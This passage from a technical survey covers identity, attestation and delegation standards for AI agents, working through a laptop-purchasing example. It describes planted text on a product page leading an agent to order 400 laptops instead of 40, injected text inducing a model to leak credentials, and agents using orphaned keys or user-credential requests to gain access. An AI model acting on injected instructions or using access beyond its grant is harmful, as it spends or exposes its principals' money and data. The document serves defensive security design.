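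A hash is a short value that a program computes from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different one. Comparing hashes can show that P's model files have changed, but not whether the change was an approved upgrade or an attack. The employer needs the files to compute a hash. If it pays another company for each call to a model, it has to rely on that company to report the version.

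Ramil and colleagues think that existing schemes give a hash too little work to do. In their view, Huang and colleagues treat it as a fixed note in the agent's record, backed only by an outside issuer. An attacker who controlled that issuer could swap the model and have the issuer certify the replacement. SPIFFE, they add, identifies the machine or software container that is running, not the model inside it. Their alternative, the ABCD framework, has four layers:

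- **Algorithmic fingerprint.** A hash and other information about the model's origin tie the identity to a particular model.
- **Behavioural fingerprint.** Measurements over time check that the agent behaves as that model should.
- **Cryptographic identity.** A decentralised identifier and its keys distinguish one agent from another.
- **Delegation.** A signed, time-limited authorisation ties the agent's actions to a responsible person.

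A thousand copies of Q would share an algorithmic fingerprint, so other systems would need the cryptographic layer to tell them apart. The behavioural layer is meant to detect a model swap without help from the issuer, because Q's measured behaviour should stop matching its declared fingerprint if somebody replaced the model.

Ramil and colleagues designed this for an open network without a trusted intermediary. They assume that attackers can see all traffic, register valid identifiers and copy models at almost no cost, but cannot break standard cryptography. They leave out trusted hardware (chips that could prove which software is running) to keep the system widely usable. Under these assumptions, they prove three theorems about detecting tampering from behaviour, resisting impersonation and many fake identities, and enforcing time limits on authority.

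Without trusted hardware, a remote party has to rely heavily on the behavioural check, which detects only differences that its measurements capture. A replacement model that matched Q on ordinary orders but changed the quantity once a month would be hard to spot. A legitimate upgrade might raise the same alarm as an attack, so a company would still need a record of the upgrades it had approved.

Changes to instructions and memory are more common than upgrades. The coalition classes an agent's configuration as static, and its current task and memory as changing. Huang and colleagues treat memory as part of what keeps a long-lived agent the same, but don't say how much of it may change. Q's working memory changes with every product page it reads. Identifiers would be useless if each page produced a new one, so Q's should stay the same. What Q reads should be recorded separately, for example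 in the data-flow history that NIST is considering.

### A thousand copies and one budget

Huang and colleagues would give each of a thousand copies of Q its own identifier. The coalition makes a similar recommendation for running instances but also allows a "crew" of collaborating agents to share a service account. That is hard to reconcile with its advice to eliminate shared accounts in the first phase of adoption. Under the IETF draft, a company that counts all thousand copies as one workload could arguably give them all the same identifier.

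Giving each copy its own name doesn't limit what the copies can do together. If each of the thousand copies inherits permission to spend $60,000, together they can spend $60 million without any one exceeding its limit. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, study this problem for agents that can edit their own code, produce several successors and later return to an older version. In their example, an agent that is allowed to spend 100 units produces two successors. A system that checks the successors one at a time approves each with the full 100 units, so the pair can spend 200.

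Permissions can combine similarly. One successor might be able to read confidential data and the other to send messages outside the company. Each permission looks acceptable alone, but together the two successors can leak the data. Zhu and Wang therefore authorise an action as a whole, including its resource, destination, purpose and amount, instead of approving those parts separately.

### Replacement, forking and rollback

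Zhu and Wang distinguish three things that an agent identifier often combines. The body is the agent's code and security-relevant configuration, which can include prompts and skills. The generation is one authorised lifetime of that body in the agent's line of descent, with a fresh sequence number and at most one parent. The allocation is the authority the generation currently holds. Two generations can have identical bodies and still be different principals with different budgets.

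A ledger outside the agents' control records every generation and what it may do. It treats the three kinds of change as follows:

- **Replacement.** The ledger blocks the old generation and activates the new one in a single step. If it used two steps, a crash between them could leave both able to place orders.
- **Forking.** The ledger blocks the parent, activates two or more children and divides the parent's remaining authority among them. If the parent had a budget *B* and has spent *s*, the children's budgets must satisfy *b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₙ ≤ *B* − *s*.
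- **Rollback.** The old code can return, but only as a new generation with a new authorisation decision. It does not get back money that earlier generations have spent, or permissions that somebody has withdrawn.

If Q has spent $15,000 of its $60,000 and splits into three, the children can have at most $45,000 between them, for example $15,000 each. A separate ceiling limits the total authority of all active generations, including how many may run at once. Successors can cooperate, but they cannot merge their grants. A joint action needs authority from one existing grant or from a new grant from outside.

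A hash can't serve as the agent's identity because restoring an old version also restores its hash. Suppose the employer finds a fault in P's new version and goes back to last month's. A system that identifies P by its hash could then accept last month's permissions again. If the restored P gets a new sequence number, the system and anyone reading the log can tell it from the earlier one.

Zhu and Wang assume an attacker who controls every agent, including its code and model, and can copy agents, restore old versions and crash the software that coordinates changes. An agent cannot approve its own successor. The evidence for a promotion must come from an independent source, and certifiers the agent controls don't count, however many there are.

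Their proofs cover replacement, forking, withdrawal of authority, rollback and self-approval. They hold only under demanding conditions:

- Every protected action has to pass through a checkpoint that consults the ledger.
- The records must be authentic, and the ledger must not lose or reverse what it has stored.
- The list of descendants must be complete.
- The checkpoint's description of an action must capture everything relevant to security.

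An API key in a configuration file could defeat the scheme if the key let Q order from S without passing the checkpoint, so a company would have to remove such keys before relying on the proofs. The ledger rejects an action when it cannot get current information, so an agent that lost its connection to the ledger would have to stop ordering.

Zhu and Wang tested a prototype on 32 decisions that they had specified in advance, running each decision with two ways of connecting the software. All 64 runs gave the expected answer, with 28 approvals and 36 refusals. A separate checker accepted all 64 records and rejected 28 others that the researchers had deliberately altered. The prototype also passed 16 crash tests and 32 tests with competing requests in different orders. Zhu and Wang then repeated the decisions with one modified agent from each of two public systems, OurArk and the Darwin Gödel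 Machine (a research system in which coding agents rewrite their own code).

The tests are good evidence that the prototype follows its rules in the chosen cases, but weaker evidence of how it would work in a company with thousands of agents and old software. The prototype also doesn't authenticate callers or check public-key signatures. A company could adopt the simplest part now by giving each restored or copied agent a new identifier and recording its parent. The shared budget takes more work because every service where the agents can spend money has to check the same ledger.

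### When the owner leaves

Ben, the contact in P's registry entry, takes a job at another company. P's code, model and task have not changed, so it can keep its identifier. His former employer should name a new contact and keep the old entry with its dates, because Ben was responsible for P when it handled the laptop order.

The frameworks give less guidance on changes of ownership than on copying. The coalition's registry stores ownership and contact details, but its lifecycle rules cover only creating, updating and decommissioning an agent, with no separate step for transferring it to a new owner. Huang and colleagues warn that dormant or orphaned identifiers can become security liabilities. If nobody replaces Ben, P may keep its access long after people have forgotten why it was granted.

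Control of the keys matters more than the name in the contact field. SpruceID would have the owning organisation manage the keys centrally, so Ben's departure would not affect them. Huang and colleagues let the agent or its designated controller hold the private keys. If the company had made Ben the controller and he kept the only copy on his own laptop, the company could lose control of P's identity when he left, and he could still sign messages as P.

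Carleton notes that agents can also come to own documents and other long-lived material, and that someone has to plan who takes these over when an agent is retired, but leaves the procedure out of the draft. If Alice left, P could keep its identifier because she is its user and not its owner, but it should no longer be able to buy anything on her authority.

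## How an agent obtains credentials and proves its identity

An agent needs a credential to prove its identity, but getting the first one is circular if the agent must already have another, such as a password. Someone would have to store that password where the agent can read it, and anyone else who read it could impersonate the agent. Workload identity systems avoid the stored password through attestation, which means checking the agent's software and the machine it runs on before issuing a credential.

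### From start-up to renewal

SPIFFE specifies the format of identifiers and credentials, and SPIRE is open-source software that issues them. SPIRE has a central server and a helper program on each machine. (Its documentation calls the helper an "agent", but it has nothing to do with AI.) If Alice's employer used SPIRE, P would get its credentials roughly like this:

1. An administrator registers P with the server, listing the properties that identify it, such as its container image, and the identifier that a program with those properties should get.
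2. The helper proves to the server which machine it is running on. It can use a document that a cloud provider has signed, or a key in the machine's security chip.
3. P starts and asks the helper for an identity over a local connection, without presenting any secret. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling and collects facts about it, such as its user account, program file and container.
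4. If the facts match the registration, P receives a new private key and a certificate signed by the server. The certificate contains P's identifier, the matching public key and an expiry time.
5. P connects to Q or to a tool and proves that it holds the private key.
6. Before the certificate expires, the helper replaces it and the key.

SPIRE's certificates last an hour by default. Such short lifetimes reduce the need to revoke individual credentials, but they make every agent dependent on the issuer. An issuer outage that outlasted the certificates would stop P and every other agent. Kasselman and colleagues write that automatic renewal removes the risk of downtime from expired credentials, which is true when the cause is an administrator forgetting to renew a certificate, but not during such an outage.

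The check in step 3 is only as reliable as the machine. An attacker who fully controls it can give the helper false facts and collect credentials for any program registered to run there.

### What counts as evidence

In the March version of their IETF draft, Kasselman and colleagues gave attestation its own layer and compared it to the identity checks people go through when they open an account. By July they had made it part of issuing credentials, under the name "posture assessment". The result can determine whether an agent gets a credential, which identifier it receives and how long the credential lasts. For example, an issuer could give P a credential that is valid for an hour if P runs on a company server, but for five minutes if it runs on a laptop.

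The July version accepts many kinds of evidence, from measurements by a security chip to an operator's assertion, but doesn't require any particular kind. Two companies could therefore both report that they attest their agents, even if one relies on tamper-resistant hardware and the other on an administrator's assertion. Related work is also unfinished, and the IETF's notes from the WIMSE group's July meeting record a request for more detail on authentication and attestation in the group's architecture document.

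The Coalition for Secure AI describes a stronger procedure for high-risk agents. The agent's code runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor designed to keep its contents hidden from the rest of the machine. The environment creates the agent's key pair internally and produces a signed report, called a quote, that ties the key to a measurement of the loaded code. An attestation service checks the quote and issues a short-lived credential. Before granting P access, a service verifies both the credential and the attestation. A thief who copied P's files to another computer would not get the key, and altered code would produce a different measurement.

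The coalition also wants these agents to have a signed manifest with the hash and version of their code. A company can require one for the model too. If the loaded model doesn't match the manifest, the system blocks the agent from high-impact actions and starts revocation. This would catch an attacker who replaced P's model file and hoped P would keep its credentials. This check works best when the employer runs the model itself, because a quote from P's machine does not cover a model on another company's servers.

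The coalition does not make it entirely clear how firm these requirements are. Its core principles require runtime attestation for agents that need higher assurance, but under its lifecycle rules, high-risk agents need strong attestation only "where feasible".

### Proving possession of the key

P sends its certificate to every service it contacts, so the certificate is not secret. To prove that it owns the certificate, P has to sign something new with the private key. The methods for doing this differ mainly in what the agent signs.

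When a browser opens an encrypted connection, normally only the website presents a certificate. In mutual TLS, both sides present certificates, and each signs data from that connection's opening exchange. An attacker therefore cannot impersonate either side by replaying a recording of an earlier exchange. Mutual TLS suits direct connections, such as one between P and Q on the employer's network.

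An agent's certificate stops identifying it to the server when a proxy ends the encrypted connection. Suppose S's ordering system sits behind a load balancer, which spreads incoming requests over several servers. The load balancer decrypts Q's request and opens a second connection to one of the servers, which receives the load balancer's certificate instead of Q's. The load balancer could pass Q's name along in a header, but the server would have to rely on the load balancer to report it correctly.

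In that situation, Q can put the proof in the request itself. Under the WIMSE group's scheme, an issuer gives Q a Workload Identity Token that links Q's identifier to a public key. For each request, Q signs a Workload Proof Token, a JWT that names the intended recipient, expires quickly, and includes a unique number and a hash of the identity token. The server can check the signature even if the request has passed through several proxies. The group has defined this only for web requests so far, but the same format could work for message queues, where the sender and recipient may never share a connection.

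A proof token does not necessarily cover the contents of the order. A faulty proxy could change 40 to 400 and leave the proof valid, unless Q had tied the proof to a separate token for that transaction. Signed HTTP messages are the better choice when the content must arrive unchanged. Q signs parts of the request, including a digest of its body, so any change to the quantity in transit invalidates the signature. If S kept a signed order for 400 laptops, an investigator could rule out a proxy as the cause.

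Developers still have to choose carefully which parts of a request to sign. In March, Kasselman and colleagues wrote that the signed components "likely cover what you'd expect". In July they replaced that remark with a warning that one component, the request target, typically covers only the path and query, not the server's name. If Q signed the path but not the server's name, someone could resend an order meant for S to another supplier that used the same path.

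DPoP, standardised by Fett and colleagues, is for services that accept OAuth access tokens. Its proof contains the request's URL and HTTP method and a hash of the access token, but it does not cover the request body. A DPoP key protects against use of a stolen token, but because any program can generate a key, it does not show which agent is using the token. The agent's identity has to come from the token or from how Q authenticated to the authorization server.

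A signature inside a request remains valid when the request passes through proxies, but an attacker who captures the request may be able to send it again. Kasselman and colleagues require implementers to consider this risk. The usual defences are short lifetimes, a named recipient and a server check for reused numbers. Without them, S could receive the same valid order for 40 laptops ten times and ship 400.

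DPoP is a finished standard, and companies already use mutual TLS with SPIFFE certificates. The IETF working group's document list, *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)*, shows that the group's specifications for proof tokens, signed HTTP messages and mutual TLS were all still drafts in June 2026.

It can also be hard to tell which combination of standards an agent needs. According to the minutes of the group's June meeting, the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), Yaron Sheffer supported the agent draft but thought it felt like a "shopping list of standards". He asked whether the WIMSE methods could handle a tool call alone or whether OAuth was also necessary. In the July version of the draft, an agent that needs an OAuth token uses its workload credential to prove its identity to the authorization server, which then issues a token describing what the agent may do with the tool.

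### Shared and static credentials

All three of the more detailed texts prefer separate, short-lived credentials, but they differ on how many exceptions to allow.

| | Kasselman and colleagues, July 2026 | NIST, August 2026 | Coalition for Secure AI, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Internet-Draft, since replaced | Blog post | Industry paper |
| Shared credentials | Each agent must have its own identifier and a credential bound to it | A bad idea "in all contexts" | Eliminate shared accounts, with an exception for collaborating "crews" |
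| Static API keys | An antipattern, unsuitable for agents | Criticised because they prove no identity and give broad access | Acceptable for legacy or low-risk agents, with frequent replacement |
| Short lifetimes | Recommended; an expiry time is mandatory | Recommended, especially for short-lived agents | Mandatory for high-risk agents and preferred for most others |
| Hardware-protected keys | Optional | Mentioned as a possible advantage of cloud deployment | Intended for high-risk, highly capable agents |

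The coalition counts financial operations as high-risk, so P and Q would fall under its strictest rules. For other agents, it borrows the assurance levels from NIST's identity guidelines. Low-risk agents can state their own identity, while riskier ones need credentials that a trusted party has verified. OWASP's Top 10 lists identity abuse as a risk to check for, but it is not a specification that a company can conform to.

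Kasselman and colleagues set the strictest requirements, including a cryptographic link between an agent and its identifier, but they still allow some bearer tokens. One of the three SPIFFE credential formats they list, the JWT-SVID, is a short-lived bearer token. A company could therefore use SPIFFE throughout and still be exposed to token theft.

Old systems are a more common obstacle. If S's ordering system accepts only an API key, Q can't use a certificate to prove its identity there. Kasselman and colleagues would let Q exchange its main credential for one that the older system accepts. Some services now support a form of this called workload identity federation, in which the service trusts the customer's own issuer and exchanges the workload's credential for a short-lived token that the service issues. Participants in the June WIMSE meeting shared links to documentation for it from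 OpenAI, Anthropic and the data platform Snowflake. With workload identity federation, P could call its language model without a stored API key.

Carleton points out that each provider defines its own rules for federation, and nobody has applied federation between platforms that host agents and the online services the agents use. This helps explain why agents on these platforms still share credentials.

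Leftover keys are dangerous even if Q has a good credential of its own. NIST warns that an agent with strictly limited permissions may still find orphaned credentials and use them to gain more access. If Q found an administrator's old key in a configuration file and used it to place an order, S's log would record the order under the administrator's identity.

The agent's credentials should also be kept from the language model. In the July version, Kasselman and colleagues prohibit giving the model access to them, because planted text could induce it to reveal them. The program around the model can add the credential after the model composes the request. In a reply on the WIMSE mailing list, Bu (2026) wrote that this separation also helps if prompt injection confuses the part of the agent that plans, because the part that uses credentials still has its own, narrower policy to enforce. That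 policy helps only if it rejects some requests the planner might make. A component that signs every order the model produces would keep Q's key secret but would not keep the orders within Alice's budget.

### Agents under a user's own account

P could also run on Alice's laptop under her account, which NIST says many developers prefer. Ordinary operating systems give most permissions to accounts, not to individual programs. P may therefore be able to read the files where Alice's other programs keep their tokens, and those programs may be able to read P's key.

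Attestation is weaker here as well. SPIRE's helper can look up which account is running P, but it would find Alice's account, as it would for any other program she runs. Checking the program file may not help either, because many agents are scripts run by a shared interpreter such as Python, and the helper would identify the interpreter instead of the script.

NIST adds that local agents are hard to include in a central registry and that they encourage people to keep static credentials in local files. It doesn't expect local agents to disappear, and suggests running them inside a hardened harness or a sandbox, such as a tightly controlled container. A container would keep most of Alice's files away from P and give the helper something distinctive to check. At the June meeting, the IETF draft's authors suggested that device management software could supply evidence for attestation on employees'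 computers. This evidence can show that the laptop meets company policy, but not which program on it sent an order.

A commenter from Atsign, which makes an alternative system, described a design in which each local agent creates its own key on the machine, so its configuration file contains a name but no secret. Logs can then show that Alice's agent acted on her authority, which is a clear improvement on the agent borrowing her password. The design doesn't by itself stop another program running under her account from using the key.

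Alice could still undo the separation by giving P her password. MCP's elicitation feature lets an agent ask its user for more information in the middle of a task. NIST warns that an agent could use this feature to request credentials and then impersonate the user. MCP's guidance advises against using it for sensitive information.

### What a verified identity leaves unproved

Like proof of possession, attestation does not help if planted text on a product page has misled Q. Q's code has not changed, so the issuer renews its certificate on time. Both checks have worked correctly, but they establish only that the order came from Q.

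Attestation compares running software with approved software. A language model's behavior also depends on what it reads, so a matching hash doesn't predict how it will respond to a particular web page. An individual Internet-Draft on dynamic attestation, on the IETF's site, is meant to narrow this gap. It sets out requirements for attesting an agent during long sessions, because its models, tools, policies and runtime context may change after the connection opens. S could then refuse an order if Q had acquired a new tool since it connected. Changes in context are harder to judge, because Q's context changes with every page it reads and evidence of a change doesn't show whether the new text was harmless.

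Some critics conclude that work on identity addresses the wrong problem. One reader of NIST's August post gave as a reason that agents are probabilistic, and objected that permissions control only what an agent can reach. Another reader pointed out that an agent is authorised at one moment but may later switch tools, delegate to another agent or find a different route to its goal. The company may then no longer be able to tell whether the agent is doing what the user intended, even if every identity is known and every permission is valid.

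The Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) goes further and argues that an agent's identity is incomplete without verified evidence of safe behaviour. The organisation asked NIST to demonstrate a system in which agents need a safety certificate, linked to insurance underwriting, before they can act in sensitive settings. Such a certificate might keep poorly tested agents out of purchasing, but it would depend on earlier tests, and the page that misled Q might not resemble anything in them.

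The usual reply is that the controls critics want require identity first. Pieter Kasselman argued at the June meeting that identity has to come before any reasoning about authorisation. If Q's requests look exactly like Alice's, S can't apply a separate spending limit to Q or notice that Q is ordering ten times its usual quantity. This is a good argument for identifying agents, but the other controls still have to be designed.

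The line between reach and behaviour also depends on how narrowly a company writes its permissions. In one of the Coalition for Secure AI's examples, an invoice agent may make a payment only if the amount is 5,000 or less, the supplier is on an approved list, the user works as an accounts payable analyst and the risk score is below 70. A similar rule limiting Q to 40 laptops would have stopped the order for 400, whatever Q had read. Applying the rule would require Q's identity. The rule would not stop planted text from leading Q to buy 40 overpriced laptops from an approved supplier for just under $60,000.

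## How authority passes from a person to an agent and on to other agents

Q can prove its identity to S with a certificate, but it has authority to spend the company's money only if someone passes that authority on. The authority starts with Alice, who gave P a task, and P hands part of the task to Q. The six OAuth steps described earlier cover the transfer from Alice to P. For the transfer from P to Q, a company can use OAuth Token Exchange, in which a program trades one token for another at an authorization server.

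### The laptop order, token by token

Suppose Alice's employer runs an authorization server that S trusts. Alice logs in and approves P's request to place orders, and P receives an access token to present to Q. Without its signature and expiry time, the token might contain these claims:

```
{
  "iss": "login.buyer.example",
  "sub": "alice@buyer.example",
  "aud": "spiffe://buyer.example/agents/purchasing/q",
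  "scope": "orders.create",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://buyer.example/agents/purchasing/p"
  }
}
```

The issuer ("iss") is the employer's authorization server. The subject ("sub") is Alice, whose authority the agents are using, and the audience ("aud") is the service that should accept the token. The actor claim ("act") identifies the agent acting for Alice.

S should reject this token because its audience is Q. Q therefore asks the authorization server for another one, and sends:

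- the subject token, which is the token that P presented;
- the actor token, which is Q's own credential;
- the audience, which is S's ordering system;
- the scope it wants, "orders.create".

P could make the request instead, but it would first have to get a credential from Q. In an example from Jones and colleagues, the service that receives a token also exchanges it, which avoids the problem. The authorization server checks both tokens, applies its own policy and issues a token for use at S:

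```
{
  "iss": "login.buyer.example",
  "sub": "alice@buyer.example",
  "aud": "orders.supplier.example",
  "scope": "orders.create",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://buyer.example/agents/purchasing/q",
    "act": {
      "sub": "spiffe://buyer.example/agents/purchasing/p"
    }
  }
}
```

The "sub" claim still names Alice. The outer "act" names Q, the current actor, and the nested "act" names P, which acted before Q. If Q passed the work to a third agent, the outer "act" would name that agent, and Q and P would each move one level deeper.

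Q gets this result only if it sends the actor token. Jones and colleagues note that a request with only a subject token cannot produce delegation. It produces an impersonation token, so S would again see only Alice. Each deployment also decides whether to authenticate the program that makes the request. A server that skips this check lets anyone with a stolen token trade it for further tokens.

The standard includes an optional claim, "may_act", that names a party allowed to become the actor. If P's token named Q in this claim, the authorization server could reject any other agent that obtained the token.

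### Why P does not count in S's decision

When S decides whether to accept the order, the standard lets it consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor, Q; earlier actors are "informational only". S can check that Alice may place orders and that Q may act for her. It must not give Q extra access on the grounds that a trusted agent such as P comes earlier in the chain. Read literally, the rule also stops S from refusing the order because of P, even if S knows that an attacker controls P.

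Granting access based on P's name is risky because the authorization server signs the whole token and P signs nothing in it, so S has only the server's signature as evidence that P took part. Refusing an order because of a suspect name is less risky, since a false entry would cost S a sale rather than $600,000 worth of laptops, but the standard makes no exception for refusals.

McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, leaves room for one. Earlier actors are background information by default, but a company may use them in its own policy. The document is an individual Internet-Draft from April that was due to expire on 1 November 2026. It also fills several gaps in the standard:

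- Each actor entry must state which issuer or naming system its identifier belongs to, and should state what kind of entity the actor is, for example an AI agent.
- An authorization server must not drop earlier actors from a chain. If the chain is longer than the server allows, it must reject the request.
- Software for chains that cross organisations should handle at least four actors.

Software that handles only one actor also conforms to the draft, so S could conform and still reject Q's token, which names two.

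None of this proves that P delegated anything to Q. The standard doesn't require the authorization server to check that the subject token and the actor token belong to the same task. If the server accepts any valid pair, a compromised Q could combine its own credential with a token from another of Alice's tasks, and the server would sign a chain describing a delegation that never happened.

Two other drafts would give S better evidence. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six ways to preserve and check a chain. It distinguishes chains that the participants only declare from chains that a recipient can verify, and it lets a company disclose only part of the chain. *OAuth Actor Receipts*, an optional companion to McGuinness's profile, would add independently signed evidence for earlier steps. Without such evidence,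 an investigator who later reads P's name in the token has to trust the server that put it there.

### The agent as an OAuth client

In the July version of the IETF agent draft, Kasselman and colleagues record the same relationship differently, putting the user in "sub" and the agent in "client_id", the claim that identifies the OAuth client. Services must use both identifiers when they decide on access. If P ordered directly from S, S would learn as much from these two claims as from an actor claim.

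In the two-agent order, Q's token would name Alice and Q, but the draft's section on access tokens provides no place for P. The draft recommends that operators be able to reconstruct the complete chain, so they would need other records of P's part.

The chain could also omit P if a company mixes the two methods. If P's first token names it only in "client_id" and Q then exchanges that token, the new chain would begin with Q, because under McGuinness's rules a token without an "act" claim contains no earlier chain. The same rules would prevent this by having the authorization server put P in an "act" claim when Alice first approves P.

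McGuinness objects to using "client_id" to identify the agent because a "client_id" identifies a registration, which several agents may share. P, Q and every copy of Q would have the same "client_id" if Alice's employer registered its whole agent platform as a single client. The objection is fair for deployments that register agents this way, but weaker against the IETF draft, which requires each agent to have its own identifier.

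### How the $60,000 limit disappears

Attenuation is the rule that authority may shrink but never grow as it passes along a chain. Let *A*₀ be the set of actions that Alice may take, *A*₁ the set that P may take for her, and *A*₂ the set that Q may take. The rule requires

*A*₂ ⊆ *A*₁ ⊆ *A*₀

and, for a chain of any length, *A*ᵢ₊₁ ⊆ *A*ᵢ at every hop *i*.

Token exchange doesn't guarantee this. Jones and colleagues suggest using scopes and short lifetimes to reduce abuse, but leave the decision to the authorization server. McGuinness also leaves the rules for reducing scope to each deployment. A badly configured server could give Q more authority than P had and still issue a correctly formed token.

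The server can follow the formula and still fail to enforce Alice's limit. Suppose S offers a single scope for purchases, "orders.create", which permits any order. Alice's instruction permits only the set *B* of orders for at most 40 laptops and at most $60,000. When P's token receives this scope, *A*₁ becomes the set of all orders. Q's token has the same scope, so *A*₂ = *A*₁ and the rule holds. S accepts the order for 400 laptops because it is in *A*₂, even though it is outside *B*.

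The limit was lost when somebody turned Alice's instruction into a scope, before P delegated anything. Kasselman and colleagues call such an instruction a "Mission". They expect a planning step to work out which permissions it requires, but do not specify how. If the language model does the planning, a misreading can give both agents too much authority without causing any later check to fail.

Scopes can also combine in unintended ways. A token exchange request that lists several scopes and several services is a request for every scope at every service. If Q wanted to read prices at one supplier and place an order at another, and used a single request, it would be asking for permission to do both at both suppliers. Q could keep the permissions separate by making two requests.

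### Three additions to OAuth

In its August post, NIST points to three specifications that could help. They solve different parts of the problem, and only one is finished.

Rich Authorization Requests, which the IETF published as a standard in 2023, replaces or supplements short scopes with structured details. A request for the laptops could include:

```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "purchase_order",
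  "actions": ["create"],
  "item": "laptop",
  "max_quantity": 40,
  "max_total": {"currency": "USD", "amount": "60000"}
}]
```

The authorization server can show these figures to Alice when she approves the request and then put them in the token. S can compare them with the order and refuse the 400 laptops, whatever Q had read. But under the standard, each service defines what the types it uses mean. S would have to define "purchase_order" and enforce its limits, and another supplier might use different fields. There is therefore no general test of whether one set of details is narrower than another, and the authorization server needs rules for each type before it can apply the attenuation formula.

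A limit on each order also doesn't limit the total. Q could place ten orders for $60,000 with the same token unless the token worked only once or S kept count. If Q used several suppliers, they would need a shared count, such as the ledger that Zhu and Wang proposed for copied agents.

Transaction Tokens protect the details of a request after it arrives. S's ordering system may consist of separate programs for stock, billing and delivery. If these programs passed Q's access token to one another, a thief who found it in one program's log could start a new order. S can instead exchange the access token for a short-lived transaction token that records the caller, the amount and a unique transaction number. According to Kasselman and colleagues, nobody can use this token for another transaction, or for the same one with a different amount.

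If Q had already entered 400, a transaction token created at that point would carry 400 unchanged through S's systems. To preserve Alice's limit, the employer would have to create the token earlier, when P accepts the task. Kasselman and colleagues allow a program to exchange a transaction token for an access token to another service, and NIST sees transaction tokens as a way to help narrow authority as agents pass it on. The access token that reached S would still need to include the limit in a form that S could process.

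The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant is for services that use different authorization servers. P presents proof of Alice's company login to her employer's identity provider and receives a signed assertion. P then exchanges the assertion for an access token at the other service's authorization server, so Alice doesn't have to log in again. All the authorization servers must trust the same identity provider. This is common when a company subscribes to several online services, but less so between a buyer and an occasional supplier. The grant helps S recognise Alice, but does not by itself specify how much she allowed P to spend. A related draft on identity chaining covers cases without a shared login.

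Transaction Tokens and the Identity Assertion grant were both working drafts in March 2026, when Kasselman and colleagues cited versions 07 and 01, respectively. In August, NIST still described both as under development. A company that adopts them now may have to change its software when the final versions appear.

### Credentials that carry their own limits

In token exchange, Q has to return to the authorization server for each new token. With some other credentials, the holder can narrow the authority they grant without contacting anyone. Macaroons are the best known of these.

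Suppose S gives Alice's employer a macaroon for placing orders. S picks an identifier, *id*, and uses a secret key *K* to compute a tag, which is a message authentication code (MAC):

*t*₀ = MAC(*K*, *id*)

Anyone who holds the macaroon can add a condition *c*ᵢ and use the old tag as the key for a new one:

*t*ᵢ = MAC(*t*ᵢ₋₁, *c*ᵢ)

The employer's server adds the condition "total at most $60,000". P adds "laptops only, at most 40" and passes the macaroon to Q with only the latest tag. Q can add another condition but can't remove P's, because that would require the earlier tag, which Q can't compute from the later one. S knows *K*, so it can recompute every tag and check every condition.

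If *C*ᵢ is the set of actions that satisfy condition *c*ᵢ, then *A*ᵢ = *A*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ. An intersection cannot be larger than either original set, so attenuation follows from how the credential works and does not depend on a server's policy. The order for 400 would fail both conditions. Even if P had misread Alice's request and written "at most 400", the employer's $60,000 limit would still block the order.

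The conditions work only if S can interpret them and rejects any it does not recognise. A basic macaroon is a bearer credential and does not record who added each condition. S could enforce the limit without being able to tell whether P or Q placed the order, so the agents would need separate proof of identity. Because S holds *K*, a macaroon is no better as evidence in a dispute than any other message authentication code.

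Zhou and Zhang's *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) surveys several systems that build on this idea. CAPMAS combines macaroons with software that chooses permissions according to the meaning of the task. AIP uses signed credentials that tie authority to particular tool calls. Zhou and Zhang point out that a language model may choose the initial permissions in systems like these. The cryptography stops later agents from expanding those permissions, but it can't correct them if they were too broad to begin with.

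### Checking the delegation at each request

Tokens and macaroons both fix an agent's limits before it acts. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, June 2026) proposes a research framework that checks the current state of the delegation each time an agent makes a request. The framework treats delegation as a contract with conditions such as "expires in 10 seconds" or "valid only on secure hardware".

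It builds on relation-based access control, which stores permissions as a graph of relationships. A document's owner may read it, for example, and so may members of a group that the owner has added. The basic check asks whether user *u* belongs to the set of users who have relation *ℓ* to object *o*:

Check(*u*, *ℓ*, *o*) is true exactly when *u* ∈ Users(*o*, *ℓ*).

Ibrahim and Li add agents, delegations and limits on resources to this graph. A "compositional operator" combines these additions with a company's existing rules, which stay unchanged. Both sets of rules have to allow an action, so no one can get around an existing restriction by adding an agent. In the laptop case, the employer's system would check Alice's purchasing rights, her delegation to P, P's delegation to Q, and the conditions on each. Under the token exchange standard, by contrast, P would not count in the decision.

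The criticism of OAuth behind this design is partly convincing. Ibrahim and Li say that OAuth was never designed to handle delegation between agents efficiently and that a chain would need multiple nested tokens. But token exchange can record the whole chain in one token, with another exchange at each hop. Ibrahim and Li's stronger objection is that a token's contents stay fixed after issue. If Alice lowered her limit to $30,000 after Q received its token, S would still see the old figure until the token expired. Short lifetimes reduce this problem, and the token in the standard's example lasts only one minute.

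Ibrahim and Li prove that their additions preserve the existing rules and that the agent checks are sound, and they measure the extra running time on large synthetic models. The design fits a single organisation best, because S would need to read or query the employer's graph to check Alice's delegation for each order.

### Agents that act for a team or for themselves

Some agents don't get their authority from one particular person. An agent that restocks a warehouse every night follows a standing policy, and a purchasing team may share an agent that takes requests from ten people. The texts differ on whether such an agent can hold authority of its own.

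| | Status | One agent | Several agents | Agent acting for itself | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | IETF standard | User in "sub", agent in "act" | Nested "act" claims; only the current actor counts | Neither delegation nor impersonation | Left to the authorization server's policy |
| Kasselman and colleagues, July 2026 | Internet-Draft, since replaced | User in "sub", agent in "client_id" | Token exchange, transaction tokens and identity chaining | Allowed; the agent gets a token with its own credential | Must lead to a grant from the authorization server |
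| McGuinness | Individual draft, due to expire in November 2026 | Requires "act" whenever there is delegation | Preserves the whole chain or rejects the request | No "act" claim | Left to each deployment |
| NIST, August 2026 | Blog post | Agent identity bound to the user or system that operates the agent | Points to Transaction Tokens | Identity may be bound to a system instead of a user | Useful, but risky if people get too many requests |
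| Ibrahim and Li | Research paper | A contract with conditions | Checks the chain at each request | Not allowed without a user's delegation | Not among the six requirements |

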